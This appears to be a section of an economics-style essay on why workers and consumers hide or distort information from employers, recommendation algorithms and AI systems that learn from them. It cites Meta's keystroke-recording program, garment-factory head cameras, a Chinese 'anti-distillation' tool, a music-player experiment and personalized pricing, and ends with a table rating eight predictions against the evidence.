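Some employers record how people work instead of relying on them to reveal it. In April 2026, Meta announced a program to record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots, to train its AI models (Roytburg 2026, citing Reuters). The company wanted its models to learn ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Employees could not opt out.

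In May, staff found flyers in meeting rooms and restrooms that called the program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (TNW, 2026). By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against it. The company then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the petition passed 1,800 signatures. The company suspended the program after a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. The article says participation would be optional if the program returned.

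Much of the objection was about privacy, as employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta would use the data to build AI that could replace them, which is closer to the ratchet effect. But the recordings were for training a general model, and one person who typed unhelpfully would hardly have changed it. Like the envelope stuffers whose rate depended on their group, each employee had little to gain by acting alone. Meta's staff organized and protested openly.

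The episode also shows why commitment is hard. Toohey quotes Meta's assurance that the data was "not used for any other purpose". A promise about how data is used can't reassure people if the company hasn't restricted who can open the files.

*Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (Yadav, 2026) reports that managers at a garment factory near Delhi fixed small cameras to tailors' heads and said the footage would impress clients and lead to higher pay. The tailors suspected it was for AI. Some pried the cameras open, put the memory cards in their phones and found that the cameras were recording their hands and voices in three-minute clips. They were trying to find out who was learning from them and why, which people need to know before they can decide what to hide.

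The clearest case of concealment comes from China, where a tool called colleague.skill was presented as a way to turn an employee into a digital stand-in that would keep working for the company indefinitely. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Work in China) reports that Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, responded within days with an "anti-distillation skill". Digital Today describes such a tool as making work documents deliberately vague so that the employer learns less from them.

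This closely matches the ratchet mechanism. The worker knows how to do the job, the employer wants to learn it, and good documentation makes the worker easier to replace. Each person's documents mainly affect that person's own job, unlike a Meta employee's keystrokes. Neither article gives the number of people who have used the tool, so the tool is evidence that the motive exists but not that the behavior is common.

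Some workers also openly sabotage AI, only partly because they fear being replaced. In a survey that Fortune (2026) covered in April, 30% of the workers who admitted sabotaging their company's AI said they feared it would take their job.

### People who know that an algorithm is watching

In the best experiment on how people behave toward a learning algorithm, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that their behavior would be used to study people's tastes. Everyone listened to some songs as they normally would, then read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned, and listened again.

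People who read that the algorithm mainly tracked "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly tracked listening time. People who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't on almost every measure. Both effects appeared even among older participants, who might have been expected to be naive.

A full explanation barely changed the warehouse workers' behavior, but the listeners' task was much easier, because someone who knows that the algorithm tracks the buttons can simply press them and loses nothing by doing so. The listeners also had no reason to hide their preferences. They wanted the algorithm to understand them, so they gave it clearer signals, as the person making staples and paperclips did for the robot.

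Some people do hide their tastes from recommendation systems in ordinary life. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they had adapted their behavior to influence an algorithm. Some ignored songs or videos they liked to avoid being shown too many similar ones. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. No one was charging them more, but what a service learned about them could still make their later recommendations worse. These are self-reports, though, and we can't tell from them how often people do this.

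*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* mentions two similar cases outside the laboratory. TikTok users changed how they scrolled after learning that the company used their scrolling to choose their videos, and Uber drivers changed which rides they accepted and canceled when the company's algorithm changed. The drivers' interests conflict with the company's more than the TikTok users' do, since Uber's algorithm affects which jobs drivers get.

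### Prices and chatbots

Sellers have good reason to learn about shoppers. Alavi and Nozari cite a 2020 study by Shiller in which browsing history alone was a very good predictor of the most a person would pay. They also cite a 2023 study by Dubé and Misra in which personalized prices raised profits substantially but had mixed effects on consumers.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that sellers could set individual prices using details as small as mouse movements and the items a shopper leaves in an online cart. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Porat's gift-card experiment suggests that such a notice alone will do little to make people refuse to buy.

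A price test at Instacart, the grocery delivery company, was closer to Amazon's test in 2000 than to the ratchet effect. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and its partners had volunteers look up the same groceries at the same time, and some saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. Instacart said the differences were random and did not depend on personal data, and it ended the tests that month. If the prices were random, shoppers could not have lowered them by hiding their tastes.

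In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, some participants avoided an AI assistant because of a vague risk of a data leak, whether the data were demographic details or anonymous answers about their preferences. On average, participants also offered to pay more than it was worth for a label that would reveal whether a future AI system handled their data safely, which they couldn't assess themselves.

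When participants were unsure how likely the seller was to have their data, they bargained less aggressively and got worse terms. Demand reduction would have meant bargaining more aggressively, but refusing could not have earned them a better price here because the algorithm made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

In February 2026, OpenAI began using past ChatGPT conversations to choose ads. If people hide more when a company can profit from what they say, users who know about the change should since have become less willing to mention their budgets, debts or plans to buy something, and those who turned the personalization off should have changed less. OpenAI has the records needed to test this.

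### How the eight predictions stand

| Prediction | Standing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People tell less to an assistant whose owner profits from the answer | Not tested | Some staff hide AI's help from their managers while using unapproved AI tools, but a manager and a chatbot differ in many ways |
| 2. Memory makes people guarded, and they hide who they are | Some support | Private browsing and separate accounts, by people's own report |
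| 3. Lasting traits are harder to learn than passing wants | Not tested | None |
| 4. Hiding grows with the expected length of the relationship | Not tested | None |
| 5. People hide more from a system that sets their own terms than from one that averages | No support yet | Meta's staff strongly resisted a system that pooled their data, though nobody compared the two kinds |
| 6. Pooled data become distorted when users coordinate | Some support | Meta's staff organized, but to stop the recording, not to falsify it |
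| 7. Seeing one's own terms change matters more than an explanation | Mixed | A short description was enough to change how people used a music player |
| 8. People are more open where they can easily leave | Not tested | None |

The music experiment suggests narrowing the seventh prediction. An explanation may be enough when the rule is simple and people lose nothing by responding. When the rule is complicated, they may need to see their own price or target change.

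The workplace evidence lacks a comparison like the one Bellemare and Shearer made with the tree planters. A company could promise some teams that their workload won't rise for a year, however much time AI saves them, and make no promise to the others. It would then ask everyone how long their tasks take and check the answers against software logs. If people hide saved hours to avoid higher targets, the teams with the promise should report shorter times. If they hide them out of embarrassment or fear of breaking a rule, the promise should make little difference.
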